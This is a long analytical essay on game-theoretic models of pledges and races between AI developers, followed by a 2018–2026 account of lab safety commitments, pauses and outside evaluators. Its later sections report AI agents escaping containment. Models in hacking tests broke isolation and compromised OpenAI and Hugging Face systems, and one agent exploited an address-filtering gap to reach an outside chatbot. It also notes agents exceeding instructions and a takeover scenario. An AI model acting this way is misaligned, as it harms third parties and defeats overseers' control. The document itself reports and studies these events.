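The same reasoning applies if one developer might secretly have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with 12 for racing alone. Such a developer always races, but it gains 5 points if its rival restrains, so it will pledge restraint like everyone else. If the probability of these payoffs is above 1/8, a rival with Aumann's stag hunt payoffs can never be 87.5% sure of restraint, so it races. If the probability is below 1/8, developers with the stag hunt payoffs may both restrain or both race, and messages do not rule out either outcome.

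McDaniel's experiment in the previous section partly supports this theory. Messages failed in the riskier version but worked well in the safer one, even though an informed player in a prisoner's dilemma gained from the partner's restraint in both. The pairs in the experiment stayed together for 16 rounds, whereas the theory covers a single encounter.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, reach a more hopeful result for two states deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Each state knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Nearly all states would most prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if they expected the other to. A small share would arm whatever the other did.

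Without talk, the small share of states that always arm is enough, under some conditions, to make an arms race certain, through what the 2001 working paper calls a multiplier effect. Suppose 1% of states always arm. States that need to be more than 99% sure that the other side won't arm then arm out of caution. If they make up another 4%, states that need to be more than 95% sure arm as well, and the fear can spread until every state arms. With talk, if the share that always arms is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

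The two results differ because of who has private information and who speaks. With one informed speaker, every type of speaker wants the message that makes the listener most likely to cooperate. When both sides have private information and both speak, the effect of a message depends on the reply, and different types can prefer different messages. Baliga and Sjöström's result also requires committed racers to be rare, and it shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, so both sides could still ignore all messages and arm.

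An example from Baliga and Morris shows how two-way talk can separate types of firm even though each firm wants the other to cooperate. Each firm has a private investment cost of 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and gains 1 if the other invests. Firms with a cost of 10 or 110 send message A, and firms with a cost of 90 send message B. If both send B, both invest. If both send A, only those with a cost of 10 invest. If the messages differ, neither invests.

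A firm with a cost of 110 never invests but wants its partner to. Its partner invests with probability 1/2 if the firm sends message A and 1/3 if it sends B, so it sends A. A firm with a cost of 90 can profit from investing only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will invest. It sends B, even though this makes its partner less likely to invest overall, because a partner that replies with B is certain to invest. Its expected payoff is about 3.7 with B and 0.5 with A.

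### Which theories fit Manchester and Barcelona

The experiments in Manchester and Barcelona give conflicting evidence about these theories. In Manchester's Aumann game, where both players communicated, at least one player broke their word in three quarters of the pairs where both had promised to cooperate. In Barcelona, where only one player communicated, promises mostly held if the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, but often failed if the sender chose the action first.

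| Theory | Manchester's Aumann game | Barcelona, writing first | Barcelona, acting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying costs | Fits if students expected little trust | Fits if students expected more trust | Fits |
| Level-k reasoning | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Lo | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Schlag and Vida | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Baliga and Morris | Fits if many players always play safe | Does not explain the effect of talk | Fits roughly |

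Schlag and Vida's theory fits Charness's data best, including the wide differences between groups when senders acted first, as expected if several equilibria were possible. It does not explain Clark and colleagues' results in the Aumann game, but it assumes one speaker and may not apply to their design, which had two. Level-k reasoning also fits only Charness's data, and only the sessions where senders wrote their messages before acting. It cannot explain why acting first made a difference, because a level-2 sender would cooperate and say so in either order.

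Baliga and Morris's reasoning fits Clark and colleagues' data better. A student determined to play safe gains from a partner's cooperation in the Aumann game but not in the Cooper game, so promises should be less informative in the Aumann game, and they were. But Baliga and Morris's theorem also assumes that only one player speaks, and it doesn't explain why messages raised cooperation so much in Barcelona.

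Lying costs can account for both experiments, because they lower the threshold belief but leave mutual distrust as a possible outcome. This explanation also requires assuming that Barcelona's students expected more trust or felt more bound by a promise marked in ink. Neither experiment measured these expectations or feelings. Lo's theory also fits both experiments, but only because it allows either result.

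## 2016 to 2026: when competition between AI developers is a stag hunt

A pledge can coordinate two developers only if each would want to hold back if it expected the other to do so. Most of the theories in the last section assume this condition holds. Models of competition between AI developers start instead from assumptions about profits, leads and disasters, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium in only some of them.

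### A race with nothing to coordinate on

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published as a journal article in 2016, sets out an early model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team whose capability minus its safety level is highest wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets less than 1, and the more hostile the teams are to each other, the less it gets.

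In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts its safety slightly is slightly more likely to win, and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. Suppose two teams are as hostile as the model allows, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and capability ranges from 0 to 1.5. Both settle on a safety level of 75%, so the chance of disaster is 25%. If both promised full safety, each would still gain by cutting a little, even if it trusted the other completely. The model has only one symmetric equilibrium for any given set of conditions, so pledges can't help teams move from a worse one to a better one. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, but such an agreement would have to change the payoffs.

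The result depends partly on the teams' options. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that can only pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, a catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival, and under some conditions the two states are in a stag hunt. This suggests that a pledge to stop at a clear line is more likely to work than a pledge to take more care, which each side could keep in name while gradually taking less.

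### A race above a safety threshold

Firms that can choose any speed may still have a restrained outcome to aim for if they can watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh showed this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), soon after Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in institutions' preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but one can happen at any time once either firm passes it. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the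 more capable firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's rises. Development costs nothing. If both firms pace, their capabilities rise exactly as fast as the threshold, without risk, but they give up the extra speed 1 − g that racing would bring. Each then loses (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth. If only one firm paces, it loses (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the true risk.

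| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to agree on restraint. When it is high, firms hardly need a promise, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. It avoids all risk until the rival catches up. At intermediate hazard levels, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither wants to slow down if its rival will race regardless. Talk could matter here, because the firms prefer the same outcome but may still fail to reach it.

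Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead, and can slow down until its rival draws level. Racing throughout is worth 0.3448 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and, by the same calculation, about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing. The leader therefore risks 1.5% of its value for a gain of about 7%, and should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to reciprocate, compared with 87.5% under Aumann's payoffs.

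The follower in this example races at full speed until it catches up, whether or not it plans to pace afterwards. The leader therefore can't infer the follower's plans from its conduct and has little to go on except what the follower says. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too much exposure to disaster. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

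The firms in this model cannot send messages. They see each other's capabilities and act on what they see. Fudenberg and Koh identify conditions in which firms could reach either of two outcomes, but this is not evidence that talk would lead them to the better one.

### How soon a rival would notice

In the middle range of hazards, pacing lasts only because a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to respond. If the hazard is constant and the rival would keep pacing regardless, a firm does better by racing than by pacing. Two firms that had to fix their speeds permanently would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. They can be in a stag hunt if each can instead plan to pace until the rival breaks away and then race.

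Developers take time to notice that a rival is cheating, because AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which new capabilities stay hidden and bring neither profit nor risk. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival reacts. The table below applies their assumptions to two firms that each either race or follow the conditional plan, with a constant hazard of 0.9. Firms get 0.400 per unit of initial profit if both follow the plan and 0.345 if both race, whatever the lag. The lag is in the model's units of time, which do not translate into months.

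| Lag | Payoff from racing against a pacer | Payoff from pacing against a racer | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.262 | None: racing is always better |

A pledge is most useful when companies would notice a breach fairly soon but not immediately. With no lag in noticing a breach, a company loses nothing by trusting its rival, because it can respond at once, so a pledge adds little. A pledge cannot help if the lag is above about 0.61, because racing is then better even against a rival that is certain to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. Pacing is sustainable at any lag if the hazard is high enough, and at none if it is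 low enough.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In their example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 50% if each team knows its own capability, and to 52% if each also knows the other's. Teams in their model choose a safety level only once. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, chooses less safety, and its rivals cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so they can also use information about a rival to punish it. AI companies keep adjusting too, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion, at least until a company thinks it is close to an irreversible lead.

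### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race each other for money in an online game, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player chose. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

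The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who had always chosen Unsafe faced a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The setback did not hurt the other player, unlike the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

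Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 338. They preregistered the predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both of these treatments, and 64% of the time in a 10% treatment that the experimenters added later. This difference may partly reflect who took part, because the treatments ran on different dates and 69% of participants in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment.

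In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people tended to follow their opponent's last move. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. Some of this could come from pairs in which both players happened to favour the same option. When the analysis gave each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the effect was less than half as large as in a comparable analysis without this adjustment, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still, since the estimated effect depended heavily on what else the analysis included.

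The instructions gave participants no way to send messages. Participants saw each other's past choices, earnings, risk and progress, so the experiment is evidence of how people respond to a rival's conduct, but not of how they respond to pledges.

Fernández Domingos and Han also analyzed a simplified game in which each player commits in advance to Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. Both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria if the maximum risk is between about 51.5% and 92.1%. At a maximum risk of 60%, two Safe players expect 59 points each and two Unsafe players expect 27.2 each. If the players choose differently, the Unsafe player expects 48.6 and the Safe player 5.4. Safe is therefore the better choice only if a player thinks the other is at least 68% likely to choose it. At 90% risk, that threshold falls to 3%, yet participants chose Unsafe as often as they did at 60%, so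 they were probably not thinking about the race in this way.

They also had a good reason not to. A player who can change course may choose Unsafe once and then copy the opponent, which beats someone who always chooses Safe by half a step at little risk. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, only those that lead to Unsafe play are stable at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. So none of the treatments is a stag hunt. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small cut in safety can be enough to win, so a pledge of restraint would have to rule out small cuts too.

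### The dispute over payoffs

People who expect the first developer of very powerful AI to gain a decisive lead usually conclude that racing is the better choice whatever rivals do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out this view in *Against racing to AGI* to criticise it. Their payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

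*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also derives a prisoner's dilemma, using a formula in which a country's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, more capability makes a country more secure whatever its rival does. The formula leaves out the harm from misaligned AI because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a future one. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the resulting prisoner's dilemma.

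Restraint can become the best reply to restraint if a disaster would hurt everyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model of this. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it and it works, that side gains W and the other loses W. With probability d, it fails and causes a disaster in which each side loses D. The expected value of building alone is (1 − d)W − dD, which is less than the 0 from mutual restraint when d is above W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster passes 10%.

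The post treats this as the point at which an agreement becomes feasible, but just past it an agreement would need almost complete trust. With the same payoffs, the threshold belief is (1 − d)W/(dD), or 90% when the probability of disaster, d, is 11%, 63% when it is 15% and 44% when it is 20%. Much also depends on how a decision-maker values winning, and one commenter on the post points out that a leader who hopes AI will save them from ageing may value it very highly.

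Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be decisive. Rivals might steal the leading model, sabotage the project or stay close enough to defend themselves. Very rapid progress could give one side a large lead, but it would also make that side more likely to lose control of its systems. They therefore lower the payoffs to 3 for racing alone and 1 for mutual racing, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

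That conclusion holds only in a strict sense. With the revised payoffs, a developer does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. It would therefore be indifferent only if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, and their case for restraint depends on those benefits to break the tie. Adding one point to the payoff for mutual restraint would lower the confidence a developer needs in its rival from 100% to 50%.

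The prospect of disaster may not be enough to stop a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

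Two competitors may also have different incentives. Under some conditions in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. When the two are nearly level, racing is often the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how bad they think losing control would be. If developers disagree about this, one may think it is in a stag hunt while its rival thinks racing is always better, and neither can easily tell what the other thinks. The uninformed players in McDaniel's experiment had the same problem, and messages helped them only when they stood to gain a lot by trusting the other player.

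### Whether a racer wants its rivals to hold back

Even when mutual restraint is an equilibrium, Aumann's objection applies if a developer that plans to race would gain from its rival's restraint. The table compares the payoffs in Aumann's game with those in four models of AI competition.

| | Both restrain | Racing alone | Both race | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
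| Fudenberg and Koh, constant hazard of 0.9, lag of 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 77% |
| Fernández Domingos and Han, 60% risk, fixed plans | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, W = 1, D = 9, 15% chance of disaster | 0 | −0.50 | −1.35 | 63% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised payoffs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 100% |

Racing alone beats mutual racing in every row, because a rival that holds back leaves the racer a larger share of the profits or a better chance of winning. The first four rows are therefore Aumann games, and the last is on the border between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that has already stopped also wants its rival to hold back. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, such a firm cannot restart, and any delay before its rival stops hurts it. So a firm would urge its rival to hold back whether or not it planned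 to do so itself.

A developer that races might want its rivals to race too. If discoveries spread quickly between companies, it might earn more when its rivals also push ahead, though Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that a rival's progress always lowers profit. A country far ahead of restrained rivals might also invite sabotage or attack, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to consider if they fear that a competitor is about to gain a decisive lead. If either effect were strong enough, a false pledge would hurt the developer that made it, so pledges of restraint would be self-signalling. Neither effect is that strong in any of the models in the table.

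If developers dislike breaking their word, the size of the gain from racing against a trusting rival can affect whether they make a false pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a constant hazard of 0.9, a racer whose rival trusts it earns 4% more than if both raced at a lag of 0.1, and 15% more at a lag of 0.5. Shortening the lag by letting rivals see internal progress sooner would therefore make a false pledge less tempting and reduce the harm to a rival that believed it.

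## 2018 to 2026: what AI developers pledged and what they did next

AI developers have made public promises about competition and safety since at least 2018. They set no penalty for breaking the early ones, and most of those did not depend on what rivals did. During 2026, developers began making promises about the pace of development itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed a few of these with actions that required some sacrifice.

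### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

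This is a promise to concede to a rival, not to slow down together, and the rival need not have promised anything in return. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a project was safety-conscious, shared its values and was close enough to AGI. The company has gone on competing with Anthropic and Google, and an outsider would struggle to show that this breaks the promise.

The promise is missing from the five principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) comes closest to it when he says he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. He also commits to being open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. But he does not mention the charter, so a rival can't tell from the text whether the 2018 promise still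 stands.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised to have staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. No company promised to slow down, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

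Sixteen companies, later rising to twenty, went further in a second set of commitments, first signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each pledged to set thresholds for the risks it would not tolerate and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. This promise of restraint applies whatever rivals do, but each company sets its own thresholds, so one that wanted to race could set them high.

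*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies' public conduct against the 2023 commitments. Companies earned a little over half of the available points on average, and OpenAI earned the most, 83%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as compliance. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit, so the scores may understate actual compliance. Coordination between rivals depends on disclosure, though, because a developer can respond only to restraint it can see. The Seoul commitments were easier to check on one point, whether a company had published a framework. The deadline for publishing was February 2025, and by the end of that year the evaluator METR had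 counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both include provisions about competitors in their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at each threshold.

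In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that would let it lower its own requirements if another developer released a model above one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the rival's.

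Anthropic began with a stricter promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In the third version, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry.

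This can be read as Anthropic breaking its word or withdrawing a promise that rivals had little reason to believe. In a stag hunt, a developer that promises to hold back whatever its rivals do will want to reconsider once they race. A promise to hold back only if rivals do too avoids this problem, because the developer would want to keep it.

The clauses set out when a company may relax its safeguards because a rival has relaxed its own, but they don't commit it to slowing down once rivals have slowed. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which was closer to the promise needed in a stag hunt.

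### OpenAI slows down alone

In July 2026 employees of the leading companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for an international framework to slow development. It had 1,134 signatories that month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Because the signatories could not commit their employers, the petition could only ask for a pledge.

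OpenAI stopped some of its work in the same month, for its own reasons. It had been testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models got past their isolation controls and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI halted development of its models after disclosing the attack.

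On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was therefore pausing work and slowing the model down, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days later, OpenAI gave Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for stronger safeguards. It planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. Deutscher (2026) covered the pause the same week in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.

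The number of separate pauses is unclear. Condon counts only two between July and late September, so the August reports may describe the July pause or a narrower slowdown of one model. The difference matters to a rival trying to learn from OpenAI's conduct, because halting all advanced training twice would have been a far greater sacrifice than delaying a few runs.

OpenAI appears to have kept a promise in its treatment of Astra. In its 2025 framework, it said it would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

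OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, at most five weeks after it announced the slowdown. Its framework allows the release of dangerous models behind strong enough safeguards, so the launch does not show that the company broke its word. But the launch gives rivals little assurance, because OpenAI writes the framework and judges the safeguards itself.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports another halt that week, unrelated to safety. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using so much of its computing power.

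### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Talk of a joint slowdown spread in early September. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on September 6 that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he expected labs to slow down voluntarily. Siddiqui adds that Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Neither man had promised anything, since Pachocki had only made a prediction and Altman had only raised a possibility.

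On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed a more definite plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that groups of AI agents could pursue goals nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet, using a lasting network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research.

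The plan has three steps, each with a different condition:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.
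2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the whole industry, and some forms of it need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which depends on whether each side can verify that the other complies.

Only the first step is a promise by Anthropic. In the second and third, Amodei describes what he would like a group to agree on, and no rival could accuse Anthropic of breaking limits that nobody had yet set. He also writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He says companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. A company can release a new model or train a more capable one without breaking this pledge. It would break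 the pledge if it refused evaluators access, or if it went ahead after they found that it had not taken enough time.

This definition makes the pledge easy to keep and hard to test. A rival that saw Anthropic release a model two months later could not tell whether Anthropic would have released it sooner without the pledge.

Altman replied the same day. Huamani and Chan report that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. He welcomed the idea of federal safety standards, but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. This goes further than Amodei's position on what companies can do without government help, but leaves open what OpenAI would do. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also said that AI development needed to slow down, but this was an opinion about the industry and did not commit his company to any action.

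Huamani and Chan also report that OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Delaying a stock market listing can cost a company a great deal, and investors can see whether the company keeps its word. But the delay is weak evidence of restraint, because a company whose agents have just attacked another firm might have trouble selling its shares anyway.

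The second and third steps soon met political resistance. After talks with China's president in late September, Donald Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

### The pause of September 25

OpenAI halted training of its newest models on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In those incidents, its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

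The immediate cause seems to have been a different incident. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's account of OpenAI's announcement, an agent escaped from a training environment on September 20. The agent, whose task was to find information, had used the search tool it was given and had tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then exploited a gap in the filtering of internet address requests to contact a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

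The pause covered training, testing and any use of the newest models that involved outside tools. It did not affect ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI sells to other businesses. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. Its training had already penalised such escapes.

These measures clearly set OpenAI back. Computing time spent on an abandoned run can't be recovered, and rivals could keep training in the meantime. On November 30 the company wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", though a rival would need to know how long the pause lasted to judge how much it had set OpenAI back. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

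The condition does not mention other companies. OpenAI stopped because its own containment had failed, and it intended to resume once it was satisfied with the repairs. Even a developer that meant to race would have reason to repair an environment its agents could escape from, since another attack could bring lawsuits or regulation. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will slow down after an accident, but weak evidence that it would slow down because a rival had promised to.

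According to the same newspaper account, Anthropic also slowed down, but by less. After its models broke out of test environments, it reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the setup of some training environments and paused non-essential training. The article gives no source for these measures, but if the account is accurate, Anthropic too was responding to its own accidents.

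### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised on September 12 to give outsiders access like an employee's. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies made a looser pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both then brought in evaluators, but on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | Access for a METR team, announced October 15 | Agreements with four assessors, signed November 16 |
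| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Internal resources that each assessment needs, such as source code, training data and unfinished models |
| Known size | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo Research for four months |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

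Anthropic kept its promise, at least in outline. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators see the private information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

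The first results appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

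The redactions show a problem that rival developers will find hard to escape. A competitor has the greatest need to know whether Anthropic is holding back, but it is also the party from which Anthropic most wants to hide the evidence, so it has to rely on METR's judgement. METR now has access to both companies, which gives each some reason to trust its conclusions about the other. But METR can compare their conduct only to the extent that they grant it similar access.

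OpenAI's version fell short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the importance of what they will study, but notes that they lack an employee's access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the Accord and hopes OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step toward Altman's stronger commitment.

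The details support both the praise and the complaint. Apollo Research will test four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and can set its own priorities within that run. Another assessor, Transluce, had said in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, so OpenAI did not choose only friendly assessors.

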